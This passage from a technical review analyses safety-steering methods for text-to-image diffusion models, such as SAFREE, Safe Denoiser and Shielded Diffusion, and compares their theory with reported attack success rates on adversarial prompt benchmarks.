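This has the form of the exact correction, with $p$ in place of the true probability $q$ of an unsafe ending. The algorithm computes $p$ from the average image, uses an overall strength set by hand, and acts only when $p$ exceeds 0.5. In the two-outcome example, the exact push at $q = 0.5$ is already half its maximum, so this cutoff omits a substantial part of the correction. The gradient also bypasses the denoising network, as in the safe-for-work sampler.

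Tan and colleagues tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with NudeNet as the grader. The detection threshold was 0.45 for UnlearnDiff and 0.6 for the other sets, which include P4D, another collection of adversarial prompts. The table gives attack success rates:

| Method | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety guidance | 0.934 | 0.747 | 0.952 | 0.676 |
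| CLIP judge | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Vision-language judge | 0.112 | 0.013 | 0.115 | 0.078 |

These results are more convincing than STG's results for nudity because the grader was not also used to guide the images. The CLIP version also worked on Stable Diffusion 3, where it reduced the rate from 0.620 to 0.215 on Ring-A-Bell and from 0.639 to 0.137 on MMA-Diffusion. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the time per image rose from 4.0 seconds to 6.7 with CLIP and 10.3 with the vision-language model. Tan and colleagues also saw high-frequency texture in some steered images, which they think may mean samples are leaving the model's normal sampling path.

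### Editing prompts and activations without a judge

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, edit the prompt embedding without examining any image. SAFREE first embeds a list of unsafe phrases, such as "Pornography", and treats the directions they span as an unsafe subspace. It then leaves out each token (a word or part of a word) of the user's prompt in turn and measures how far the average of the remaining tokens lies from that subspace. If leaving out a token gives a distance more than 1% above the average for the other tokens, SAFREE treats the token as unsafe and replaces its embedding $e$ with

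$$e' = P_I\,(I - P_C)\,e .$$

The matrix $P_C$ projects onto the unsafe subspace, so $I-P_C$ removes the unsafe component. $P_I$ then projects the result onto the space spanned by the prompt's embeddings, to keep it usable by the network. This second projection can restore part of the unsafe component, so the new embedding may still contain some of it.

SAFREE uses the edited prompt only for the first $N$ denoising steps, where $N$ is $10\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(1-\cos)$, rounded, and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the original and projected embeddings. Yoon and colleagues describe this rule as adapting the strength of the filter to the prompt, but for similarities between 0 and 1 the formula gives only 5 to 7 steps. Another component weakens some low-frequency features of the image.

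SAFREE chooses its edit from the prompt alone, without estimating the probability of an unsafe ending, so runs that would have ended safely receive the same edited prompt as runs that would not. In tests by Tan and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reduced the attack success rate to 0.088 on Ring-A-Bell, slightly better than their CLIP judge, but only to 0.590 on MMA-Diffusion. Yoon and colleagues report similar figures of 0.114 and 0.585. On Stable Diffusion 3, they report that the rate fell from 0.646 to 0.430 on Ring-A-Bell and from 0.528 to 0.165 on MMA-Diffusion.

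Na and colleagues obtained a much worse result for SAFREE, with 64% of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images unsafe on Ring-A-Bell. They attribute the difference to using the official Ring-A-Bell prompts, which are harder than those in the SAFREE paper.

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeDIG, which acts on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers its layers compute. Xue and colleagues record activations for pairs of prompts, one harmful and the other minimally rewritten to be safe. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a small number of active features, on the differences between the paired activations. To cover a new type of harm, they keep the encoder and retrain only the decoder on a few examples.

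During sampling, SafeDIG changes an activation $a$ in one of two ways:

$$\text{Blend: } a' = (1-\beta)\,a + \beta\,\hat{a}, \qquad \text{Repel: } a' = a - \gamma\,(\hat{a}_{\text{harm}} - a).$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction and $\hat{a}_{\text{harm}}$ is a reconstruction from the harmful features only. Blend moves the activation towards $\hat{a}$, and Repel moves it away from $\hat{a}_{\text{harm}}$. The strengths $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are settings, not probabilities. Xue and colleagues caution that the difference between paired prompts does not perfectly isolate a safety direction. Steering worked most reliably in the middle blocks, where the model combines text and image information.

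They tested SafeDIG on I2P with ten images per prompt and counted an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it:

| Method | FLUX.1 Dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 24.7% | 45.7% |
| SAFREE | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| SafeDIG | 11.5% | 25.7% |

SAFREE made FLUX less safe than no protection, although Xue and colleagues had to adapt it to this model themselves. SafeDIG roughly halved the share of unsafe images on both FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. It had a smaller effect on the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe image in ten attempts, which fell from 54% to 38% on FLUX and from 78% to 55% on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

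## Safe Denoiser and Shielded Diffusion: steering away from reference images

Some unwanted content is easier to show than to describe. Given the prompt "If Barbie were the face of the world's most famous paintings", Stable Diffusion 1.4 imitates Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. The prompt names neither the artist nor the painting, so a text filter has nothing to remove. Kim and colleagues used four versions of *The Scream* as reference images and steered the sampler away from them. In their examples, the resulting images still showed Barbie but no longer had Munch's style.

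Safe Denoiser approximates an exact formula for the safe prediction. Shielded Diffusion is simpler: it keeps the predicted image at least a set distance from every reference image.

### The identity behind Safe Denoiser

Let $D(x_t)$ be the predicted clean image. Let $D_{\text{safe}}$ and $D_{\text{unsafe}}$ be the averages over only the safe and only the unsafe images that could have produced $x_t$. The overall average combines the two according to their probabilities, with $q$ again the probability of an unsafe ending:

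$$D = (1-q)\,D_{\text{safe}} + q\,D_{\text{unsafe}} .$$

Solving for $D_{\text{safe}}$ gives the theorem on which Safe Denoiser rests:

$$D_{\text{safe}} = \frac{D - q\,D_{\text{unsafe}}}{1-q} = D + \frac{q}{1-q}\left[D - D_{\text{unsafe}}\right].$$

Kim and colleagues write the weight as

$$\beta^*(x_t) = \frac{Z_{\text{unsafe}}\;p_{\text{unsafe},t}(x_t)}{Z_{\text{safe}}\;p_{\text{safe},t}(x_t)},$$

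where $Z_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $Z_{\text{safe}}$ are the overall shares of unsafe and safe images, and the two densities describe their noised versions. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the odds $q/(1-q)$.

The identity expresses the exact correction in terms of predictions instead of scores. Tweedie's formula gave $\nabla\log h = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}(D_{\text{safe}} - D)$, so replacing $D$ with $D_{\text{safe}}$ has the same effect as adding $\nabla\log h$ to the score. A sampler with the exact $D_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $\beta^*$ would therefore perform the $h$-transform.

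Kim and colleagues tested the weight in a toy example. With half the theoretical weight, some samples landed in the unsafe region. With the full weight, the samples avoided it and covered the whole safe region. With double the weight, the samples also avoided safe points near the unsafe region.

This pattern follows from the identity, because the full correction equals $q\,(D_{\text{safe}} - D_{\text{unsafe}})$. When an unsafe ending is almost certain, $D$ is close to $D_{\text{unsafe}}$, so half the correction moves the prediction about halfway to the safe average, and double the correction overshoots that average by about as much as the original prediction fell short. In the two-outcome example, where the safe image is $+1$ and the unsafe one $-1$, the resulting predictions are about 0 and $+3$.

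### What the algorithm computes

The model supplies $D$, but the other two quantities depend on every safe and unsafe image it could make. Kim and colleagues estimate them from $N$ unsafe reference images $y_1,\dots,y_N$:

$$\hat{D}_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{\sum_n k_n\,y_n}{\sum_n k_n}, \qquad \hat\beta = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_n k_n .$$

Here $k_n$ measures how close the current sample is to reference $n$, and $\eta$ is a constant they tune by hand. In the published algorithm, $k_n$ is the density of reaching $x_t$ by adding noise to $y_n$. For text-to-image generation, they replace it with $k_n = e^{-\lVert z-y_n\rVert^2/2b^2}$, with the same bandwidth $b$ at all noise levels. *Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same authors, adds that $z$ is the predicted clean image, not the noisy sample.

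| | Theorem | Text-to-image algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prediction | Average over all unsafe images | Weighted average of $N$ references |
| Weight | Odds $q/(1-q)$ | Average closeness times $\eta$ (0.03 with SLD, 0.33 with SAFREE) |
| Closeness | Noising density of $x_t$ | Fixed bandwidth (1.0 with SLD, 3.15 with SAFREE), measured from the predicted clean image |
| Small weights | Kept | Set to zero below a threshold |
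| Active steps | All | 780 to 1000 of 1000 |

The estimated weight keeps only the numerator of $\beta^*$, because computing the denominator would require a pass through billions of safe training images at every step. Kim and colleagues argue that the numerator captures the trend, since it rises as a sample becomes more likely to be unsafe. This is not always true, because the numerator measures only how common a noisy sample is among unsafe images, and the odds of being unsafe also depend on how common it is among safe ones.

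The two-outcome example shows the effect of this change alone. The table uses the published noising density at $\bar\alpha = 0.5$ and a single reference, $-1$. This is the only unsafe value, so the unsafe prediction is exact. The constant $\eta$ makes the weight correct at $x=-1$.

| Noisy sample $x$ | Exact weight | Numerator times constant | Resulting predicted clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | 31.8 | 0.38 | $-0.92$ |
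| $-1$ | 1.88 | 1.88 | $1.00$ |
| $0$ | 0.11 | 1.24 | $3.04$ |
| $+1$ | 0.007 | 0.11 | $1.21$ |

The exact weights give a prediction of $+1$ in every row. No single constant can correct the estimated weights at both $x=-2$ and $x=0$. At $x=-2$ an unsafe ending is almost certain, but the estimated weight falls because few noised unsafe images lie that far out. At $x=0$ the estimated weight is 11 times too large, because the formula does not account for the safe image, which most samples there come from.

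The threshold prevents some unnecessary steering of safe samples. In a test with SAFREE, Kim and colleagues found that an intermediate threshold gave the lowest attack success rate, better than steering every sample. They steer only during steps 780 to 1000, while the overall composition is forming, because late in sampling the average of the references acts as noise that disturbs fine detail. Exact conditioning would continue after that to correct any sample that was still likely to end unsafe.

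Safe Denoiser corrects the prediction for the empty prompt and then adds the usual guidance towards the user's prompt. The same noisy image with the same empty-prompt prediction therefore gets the same correction whether the prompt is harmless or produces unsafe images 96% of the time. Conditioning on $p_{\text{safe}}$ for a particular prompt would require the odds for that prompt, which can be very different in these two cases.

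### How a weighted average becomes a single image

Weights of this kind tend to concentrate on one reference, because a squared distance adds up differences over all elements of the latent. Stable Diffusion 1.4 latents have 16,384 elements, so two latents that typically differ by 0.8 per element are about 100 apart. Suppose the predicted clean image is at distance 100 from one reference and 101 from another. With a bandwidth of 3.15, the ratio of their weights is

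$$\exp\!\left(\frac{101^2 - 100^2}{2 \times 3.15^2}\right) \approx 25{,}000 .$$

For a one-element latent with the same difference per element, the ratio would be 1.0006. In high dimensions, a 1% difference in distance is enough to make the "average" practically equal to the nearest reference.

Using the true noising density does not prevent this. At $\bar\alpha=0.01$, very early in sampling, the random noise in $x_t$ typically shifts the log weight ratio of two references that are 100 apart by about 10 in either direction, so one weight is usually thousands of times larger than the other. Which reference gets the larger weight then depends largely on the noise.

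The true unsafe prediction at this stage is a blur of the many unsafe pictures that could have produced the sample. A single reference is a sharp picture with a particular background, pose and colour scheme, so pushing away from it changes those features as well as the unsafe content.

The published formulas also leave the scale of the weight unclear. At a distance of 100 and a bandwidth of 3.15, $k_n$ is about $10^{-219}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Safe Denoiser does change images, so its software presumably rescales the distances or the weights. A much wider effective bandwidth would prevent the collapse, but all references would then get similar weights, and the unsafe prediction would be nearly the same blur for every sample.

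Unsafe images unlike any reference get little or no correction. For these images, all the $k_n$ are small, so the estimated weight falls below the threshold and the sampler continues unguided, even if the true probability of an unsafe ending is close to 1. Kim and colleagues found that the attack success rate fell as they increased the number of references from about 200 to about 500, and *Safety-Guided Flow* says the set must be large and diverse enough to cover the unsafe distribution.

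### Results with 515 reference images

For the nudity tests, Kim and colleagues used 515 reference images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated from the I2P prompts and that NudeNet scored above 0.6. They usually combined Safe Denoiser with a text-based method. The table gives attack success rates:

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety guidance | 0.797 | 0.809 | 0.962 |
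| Safe Denoiser alone | – | – | 0.633 |
| SLD | 0.481 | 0.629 | 0.881 |
| SLD + Safe Denoiser | 0.354 | 0.526 | 0.481 |
| SAFREE | 0.278 | 0.353 | 0.601 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 0.127 | 0.207 | 0.469 |

Safe Denoiser and SAFREE are about equally effective on MMA-Diffusion, and combining them works better than using either alone. If the two methods removed unsafe images independently, about 40% of the images would remain unsafe instead of 46.9%, so they fail on the same prompts more often than chance would predict. The largest gain is for SLD on MMA-Diffusion, where the prompts contain little that text-based methods can use. Kim and colleagues credit this gain to guidance that depends only on images.

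The results on the smaller prompt sets are less precise. On Ring-A-Bell's 79 prompts, the rates correspond to 22 unsafe images for SAFREE alone and 10 for SAFREE with Safe Denoiser. Kim and colleagues report no error bars, citing limited computing resources. They also used NudeNet both to select the reference images and to grade the results, so nudity that it misses could not enter the reference set or count as a failure.

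Safe Denoiser used 3,000 reference images for the seven categories of CoPro prompts. It lowered the average probability of an inappropriate image, as measured by the Q16 classifier, from 0.223 to 0.187 for the otherwise unprotected model and from 0.153 to 0.144 when added to SAFREE. Without SAFREE, the probability fell most for self-harm prompts, from 0.319 to 0.209. But adding Safe Denoiser to SAFREE raised the probability in two categories, from 0.144 to 0.161 for illegal activity and from 0.150 to 0.159 for shocking content.

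Two experiments without text prompts show the distribution more clearly. In one, Kim and colleagues tried to stop a face-generating model from producing female faces, using 1,000 photographs of women as references. The share of faces that a classifier labelled female fell from 64.0% to 55.6%. Exact conditioning would have reduced it to zero, apart from classification errors.

In the other experiment, an ImageNet model had to avoid Chihuahuas. When Chihuahuas were requested, a classifier recognised one in 68% of the images without guidance and in none with Safe Denoiser. But for the other 999 classes, the share of images recognised as the requested class fell from 76% to 14%. Exact conditioning would have left these classes almost unchanged, since a request for a truck rarely produces a Chihuahua. The drop therefore shows that the estimated weight can be far from the odds. This version of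 the algorithm had no threshold and acted between steps 200 and 800, so the settings used for nudity may do less damage.

### The claim of safety guarantees

In a February 2025 draft, Kim and colleagues wrote that the final samples are "theoretically guaranteed to be safe". The later version omits this sentence but still describes a method that offers "safety guarantees" on generated images.

The claim is correct for the ideal safe denoiser. It has both a distributional and a membership guarantee if its predictions and weight are exact and the other conditions for exact conditioning hold.

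The algorithm has neither a distributional guarantee nor a membership guarantee. A distributional guarantee would need a bound on the difference between the estimated and exact corrections, and Kim and colleagues provide none. Even with unlimited references, the estimated weight does not approach the odds, because the estimate still omits the denominator. Membership also fails in practice, since NudeNet flagged 46.9% of the MMA-Diffusion images from the strongest combination in the table that includes SAFREE. The theorem motivates the direction of the correction, but the evidence for safety comes from the experiments.

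### Shielded Diffusion

Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Shielded Diffusion*, define the forbidden set geometrically. They surround each reference image $y_n$ with a shield, a ball of radius $r$, and try to keep the finished image outside all shields. Their method, sparse repellency (SPELL), adds the following to the predicted clean image $D$:

$$\Delta = \sum_n \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r}{\lVert D-y_n\rVert} - 1\right)(D-y_n).$$

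If the prediction is 45 units from a reference and the radius is 60, the factor is one third, so the push moves the prediction 15 units outward, to the edge of the shield. A prediction outside every shield stays as it is. Kirchhof and colleagues sometimes multiply the push by 1.6, which gets samples out of the shields earlier.

Shielded Diffusion starts from the same principle as exact conditioning, with "the finished image lies outside all shields" as the condition, and identifies the required correction as Doob's $h$-transform. This correction is intractable, so a first attempt approximated the possible images by a Gaussian centred on the prediction. The strength of the resulting push was hard to set, and the push never became exactly zero, so the paper uses the simpler rule instead.

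SPELL acts only when the average image is inside a shield, regardless of how likely the finished image is to end up there. In the two-outcome example, put a shield of radius 0.5 around the unsafe value $-1$. At $x=-1$ the average image is $-0.31$, outside the shield, so SPELL does nothing even though there is a 65% chance that the finished image will be unsafe. At $x=-2$ the average is $-0.94$, and SPELL moves it to $-0.5$, the edge of the shield. The exact correction moves it to $+1$, the only safe image.

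SPELL has a membership guarantee, provided that the shields do not overlap. The push places every corrected prediction at least $r$ away from all references. In the last step the sampler adds no noise and returns the corrected prediction, so the finished image is also at least $r$ away. Because this argument needs only the last step, a sampler that applied the push only then would have the same guarantee, even if it returned a slightly altered copy of a protected picture. A version that stops steering before the last step loses the guarantee.

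The guarantee concerns distance in the latent space, where Kirchhof and colleagues observe that images with similar colours and composition are close together. It therefore suits near-copies better than a category such as nudity, whose members can look very different. Covering a whole category would take shields large enough to fill the gaps between references. These shields would overlap, and Kirchhof and colleagues note that the pushes from overlapping shields can cancel if a sample moves toward the middle of them.

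The experiments in Shielded Diffusion tested copying and variety, not harmful content. In the copying test, the researchers shielded all 1.2 million ImageNet training images and generated 50,000 new ones. Without SPELL, 7.60% of the new images fell inside a shield, and the paper's examples of these are near-copies of training images. SPELL reduced the share to 1.08% with the fastest search for nearby references and to 0.16% with the most thorough one. The search is approximate and can miss a shield, which helps explain why the rate did not reach zero. The search also raised the time per image from 2.4 to 13.5 seconds.

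In the variety test, the references were other images generated for the same prompt, so each new image had to differ from the others. For Stable Diffusion 3, this raised the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set, from 3.7 to 4.7.

### One kernel distance for both methods

*Safety-Guided Flow* derives a push from the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. It depends on a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two points. Here the kernel is $k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2b^2}$, one distribution is the current sample alone, and the other is the set of references. The squared distance is then

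$$E(x) = \text{constant} - \frac{2}{N}\sum_n k(x,y_n).$$

Increasing this distance makes the sample less similar to the references. Its gradient is

$$\nabla E(x) = \frac{2}{b^2}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n k(x,y_n)\right)\left[x - \frac{\sum_n k(x,y_n)\,y_n}{\sum_n k(x,y_n)}\right].$$

The round brackets contain the average closeness from Safe Denoiser's weight, and the square brackets contain the difference between the sample and the weighted average of the references. If we fix the bandwidth and replace $x$ with the predicted clean image, the gradient equals Safe Denoiser's push up to a positive constant. The threshold and time window only determine when Safe Denoiser applies the push.

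This result is about the algorithm, not the theorem behind it. The exact correction depends on both the safe images and the references, but $E$ depends only on the references, so two models with entirely different safe images would receive the same push for the same prediction. Even if the average closeness were proportional to $q$, the gradient would be proportional to $-\nabla q = \nabla h$, without the division by $h$ that makes the exact correction strong when a safe ending is unlikely.

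The match with SPELL is much looser. For a single reference, both pushes point directly away from it. *Safety-Guided Flow* shows that a suitable bandwidth can make their sizes equal at one chosen distance inside the shield, as long as SPELL's push there is not too strong relative to the kernel's. A separate rule must then switch the kernel push off outside the radius. With a radius of 1, both strength constants set to 1, and the sizes matched at a distance of 0.5, the pushes are:

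| Distance from the reference | SPELL | Kernel push before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.88 |

SPELL's push is strongest near the reference, where the kernel push almost vanishes. The two pushes have the same direction everywhere and the same size at the matched distance, but a sampler would behave differently with each. SPELL's membership guarantee does not apply to the kernel push, which may not move the prediction out of the shield.

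*Safety-Guided Flow* also uses the gradient as a standalone method, but only early in sampling. It sets the bandwidth from the distances to nearby references instead of fixing it, so that the kernel is about 0.05 at a typical distance. In the earlier example with distances of 100 and 101, the weights would then differ by about 6% instead of a factor of 25,000, so the push would point away from a blend of many references.

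With the same 515 references and SAFREE, this method reduced the attack success rate to 0.051 on Ring-A-Bell, 0.164 on UnlearnDiff and 0.423 on MMA-Diffusion, compared with 0.127, 0.207 and 0.469 for Safe Denoiser. On Ring-A-Bell, that is 4 unsafe images compared with 10. With SLD, the MMA-Diffusion rate was 0.297, compared with 0.481 for Safe Denoiser. The method cut the UnlearnDiff rate by 44% relative to SLD alone and 54% relative to SAFREE alone. *Decoupled Safety Control*, which uses this method as its main baseline, reports cuts of 90.5% and 61.2% on the UnlearnDiff prompts.

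## Learning the probability of a safe outcome

Safe Denoiser cannot compute the probability of an unsafe outcome because it uses only unsafe reference images. A network trained on both safe and unsafe images can estimate $h$, the probability of a safe outcome, and the gradient of $\log h$ gives both the direction and the strength of the exact correction. The training examples can come from noised photographs or from the image model's own runs.

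### Regression on yes-or-no labels

The method of Jaiswal and Farooque needs only a check that answers yes or no for a finished image:

1. Label each clean image $x_0$ in a collection with $y = 1$ if it passes the check and $y = 0$ if it fails.
2. Pick a random noise level $t$ and add that much noise to the image.
3. Train a small network $f(x_t, t)$ to predict $y$, with squared error as the loss.
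4. During sampling, add $w\,\nabla_x \log f(x_t,t)$ to the score, where $w$ is the guidance weight.

The network learns $h$ although every label is 0 or 1. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. If 70% of them pass the check, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.7. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f-h)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[h(1-h)\big].$$

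The second term does not depend on $f$, so the loss is smallest when $f = h$. The more common cross-entropy loss has the same optimum. The method is therefore a form of classifier guidance with "passes the check" as the label. Jaiswal and Farooque do not present it as a new estimator.

The check can be any program because the method does not differentiate through it. Sampling does not run the check, and training does not run the image model. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, guidance made sampling only 5% to 6% slower.

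### Why the signal fades at high noise

Heavily noised images contain little information about the label, so the training loss barely distinguishes a perfect network from one that gives the same output for every image. In the two-outcome example, 90% of finished images are safe. When $\bar\alpha = 0.01$ and only 1% of the signal's variance remains, a network that always outputs 0.9 has a loss of 0.0900, and a perfect one has a loss of 0.0897.

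This difference in loss equals the variance of $h(x_t,t)$ across noisy samples. Jaiswal and Farooque prove that the variance never increases as noise is added and that it tends to zero. It never increases because $h$ at a high noise level is an average of $h$ over the less noisy images that could have led to the current one, and averaging cannot increase variance. They also derive an explicit bound, but it grows with the number of pixels, and for CIFAR-10 images it is uninformative until $\bar\alpha$ is well below 0.001.

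The exact push, $\nabla\log h$, can never be longer than $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,D/(1-\bar\alpha)$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two clean images. This bound approaches zero as noise increases, so a weak push at high noise is correct, and a better-trained network would not make it strong. Measured values fall much sooner than the bound requires. For handwritten digits, with "is a 3" as the condition, the variance of the learned $h$ fell by a factor of 492 between steps 100 and 900, and the average length of $\nabla\log h$ fell from 2.32 to 0.225.

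### The factor 1/h and the equal-step test

Within one noise level, the push varies from sample to sample because $\nabla\log h = \nabla h/h$. If $h$ is equally steep at two samples, but the probability of a safe outcome is 0.5 for one and 0.01 for the other, the push on the second is 50 times as strong.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, Jaiswal and Farooque deliberately ignored this factor and pushed every sample at a given noise level the same distance. The table shows results for one of their three classifiers, with a guidance weight of 2. The average push at each noise level was the same in all three versions. The second constraint requires the top half of the image to be brighter than the bottom half by a set margin.

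| Constraint | Length of the push | Images that pass | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red pixels | As computed | 99.0% | 52.6 |
| | Equal for all samples | 80.6% | 51.9 |
| | Proportional to $1/h$ | 89.0% | 53.1 |
| Brighter top half | As computed | 99.7% | 39.6 |
| | Equal for all samples | 82.5% | 40.7 |
| | Proportional to $1/h$ | 94.3% | 39.3 |

FID hardly changed, so the drop in success did not come with better images. The $1/h$ version recovers only part of the lost success because the steepness of $h$ also differs between samples.

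Equal lengths also did worse in all 26 further configurations, but the loss varied from 1.1 to 22.4 points. When the condition was that the image show a cat, the loss was only 1.2 to 4.4 points. This condition may be more relevant to safety than the red-pixel condition, because nudity, like a cat, is something the image depicts rather than a statistic of its colours.

Many guidance methods also fix the length of the push at every noise level. With the same red-pixel classifier at a weight of 5, all images passed either way, but FID was 187.0 with a fixed length and 62.8 without. Some fixed-length samples collapsed into a red field with a small object in it. A fixed-length push has its full strength at the first step, where this classifier was right 72.5% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always answered "no" (73.2%).

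### How close the learned correction comes to the exact one

At a weight of 1, practically every image would pass if $h$ were exact, but with the learned $h$, 80.3% passed the red-pixel check and 90.9% the brightness check. The tests reported above therefore use larger weights, which the theorem about exact conditioning does not cover. Even at a weight of 15, a separate classifier recognised a cat in only 71.5% of the images meant to show one, up from 14.2% without guidance.

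Guidance still saves computation compared with rejection sampling. For the rare red-pixel constraint described earlier, rejection sampling took more than 50 times as much computation per successful image. For constraints that 31% and 23% of the images met, it took 3.0 and 4.2 times as much. These figures exclude training, which took about seven minutes per constraint. At the reported sampling speeds, the time saved makes up for training after roughly two dozen images for the rare constraint and several hundred for the common ones.

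The largest test guided Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards nearly grey images. Jaiswal and Farooque labelled 30,000 COCO photographs, of which 6.1% were grey enough to pass, and trained a network on the photographs' latents. The share of generated images that passed rose from 7.2% without guidance to 33.1% at a weight of 10 and 60.0% at a weight of 75, the largest tested. The CLIP score barely changed, at 25.96 compared with 26.19. Drawing five candidates at every step and keeping the best one reached only 9.0% and took 16 times the sampling time.

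The advantage of the natural step size did not clearly carry over to this model. A classifier with a fixed-length push reached 65.1% at a weight of 10, slightly better than the best result above, but only 24.7% at a weight of 75. Jaiswal and Farooque do not claim the equal-step result for latent diffusion.

They attribute the need for large weights to classifier-free guidance, which inflates the model's noise prediction. Another likely cause is that the network receives the noisy latent and the noise level but not the prompt, so it estimates how often a photograph from the whole collection would pass. The rate for a particular prompt can be very different. Suppose 10% of the collection is unsafe but a prompt gives 96.2% unsafe images. In the two-outcome example at $x = 0$ and $\bar\alpha = 0.5$, the noisy sample is equally compatible with both outcomes, so the true unsafe probability is 0.962.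 The network outputs 0.1, which makes its push about a tenth of the correct one.

All of these checks concern colours, brightness, digits, everyday objects or properties of molecules. None of the experiments measures nudity or violence, or uses adversarial prompts.

### The safe probability for the data and for the model

Regression on noised photographs estimates how likely it is that a real photograph, noised until it looked like $x$, was safe. Call this $h_{\text{data}}$. Conditioning the sampler itself requires $h_{\text{model}}$, the probability that this sampler will produce a safe image if it continues from $x$. The two agree if the model reproduces the data perfectly. Otherwise, under technical conditions, Jaiswal and Farooque show that

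$$h_{\text{data}}(x,t) - h_{\text{model}}(x,t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^t g(\tau)^2\; e_\tau(x_\tau)\cdot\nabla h_{\text{data}}(x_\tau,\tau)\,d\tau\right],$$

where $e_\tau$ is the true score minus the score that the sampler uses, and the average is over the sampler's runs from $x$. An error in the score matters only to the extent that it points in a direction in which the safe probability changes. This fits their calibration test, in which a sampler with fewer steps changed the red-pixel share and made the estimate of $h$ worse. The share of images that met the brightness constraint stayed at 21.8%, and the estimate for that constraint stayed as accurate as before.

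Sampling from $p_{\text{safe}}$ therefore requires $h_{\text{model}}$, but estimating it takes far more computation. To train a comparison network on the digit model's own runs, Jaiswal and Farooque called the denoiser five million times and obtained 5,000 labelled outcomes. Noising existing images requires no denoiser calls, and each labelled image yields a new training example at every noise level.

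### Learning from the model's own runs

Guo and colleagues accept this cost. They run the unguided sampler many times, keep the intermediate states $x_t$, and record whether each run ended in the required set. A network then learns to predict the outcome from the states:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\int_0^1 \big(f(x_t,t) - \mathbf{1}_{\text{safe}}(x_0)\big)^2\,dt .$$

They call this the martingale loss because the safe probability along an unguided run is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current value. The regression formula is unchanged, except that $x_t$ and $x_0$ now come from a single run of the sampler, so the minimiser is $h_{\text{model}}$. All the training runs come from the fixed, unguided sampler. Methods that treat guidance as a control problem usually have to generate new runs as the guidance changes, which can make training unstable.

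Learning $h$ still takes many runs when safe outcomes are rare. For a prompt with 3.8% safe output, 5,000 runs contain only about 190 safe endings. A deployed system would also need $h$ for many prompts, so the network would have to take the prompt as an input and learn from runs on a wide range of prompts. Guo and colleagues do not test a network trained this way.

It is also possible to estimate $h$ during sampling, without training. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform*, pause at the current state and simulate $M$ complete continuations. The share that end in the required set estimates $h$. For its gradient they use the identity

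$$\nabla_x h(x,t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{safe}}(x_0)\;\nabla_x \log \phi(x' \mid x)\big],$$

where $x'$ is the first state after $x$ and $\phi$ is the Gaussian density of that step. The derivative acts only on the Gaussian, so the check may be a yes-or-no program.

Guidance then requires dividing the estimated gradient by the estimated $h$, which may be close to zero. Zhu and colleagues replace any estimate below a threshold with the threshold. This keeps the push finite but weakens it where exact conditioning would push hardest. If $h$ is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.05, the push is 50 times too weak. Takakura and colleagues found a large bias in estimators of this type even for a one-dimensional Gaussian.

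The basic version is also slower than rejection sampling for most prompts. With 50 steps and 20 continuations from each, it calls the denoiser about 25,500 times, enough to generate 510 ordinary images. Rejection sampling needs about 26 images when 96.2% of the output is unsafe. Zhu and colleagues use a more efficient version in their experiments on reinforcement learning from recorded data, not images. They prove that with high probability the output is close to the target in total variation.

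### An accurate probability can have an inaccurate gradient

The sampler uses $\nabla\log h$, but the training losses above measure errors in $h$. A small error in $h$ can come with a large error in $\nabla\log h$. For example, adding a ripple $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ to a perfect estimate of $h$ makes the probability wrong by at most 0.001 but its slope wrong by up to 10.

Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, use this kind of ripple to construct a sequence of classifiers whose predictions become perfect while their guidance errors grow without limit. They also bound the guidance error for classifiers that are as smooth as the true probabilities. If the average KL divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities is $\varepsilon^2$, the mean squared error of the guidance in $d$ dimensions is at most of order $d\,\varepsilon$,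 up to logarithmic factors, and no better general rate is possible.

This guarantee is weak for images. A Stable Diffusion 1.4 latent has 16,384 dimensions, so if we ignore constants, the bound falls below 1 only when the KL divergence is less than about $4\times10^{-9}$. To halve the bound, we must reduce the divergence fourfold. Real classifiers may do much better than the worst case, but we can't conclude this from their accuracy alone. Sahu and colleagues recommend choosing classifiers for smoothness as well as accuracy.

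Jaiswal and Farooque checked the gradient directly on handwritten digits. They simulated 1,000 continuations from each of 50 noisy images and estimated the correct direction from the outcomes. From step 400 upwards, the average cosine similarity between this estimate and the network's direction was 0.47 to 0.54, an angle of roughly 60 degrees. Error in the estimate lowers the similarity somewhat. Random directions would have a similarity of about zero, so the learned gradient is informative but far from exact.

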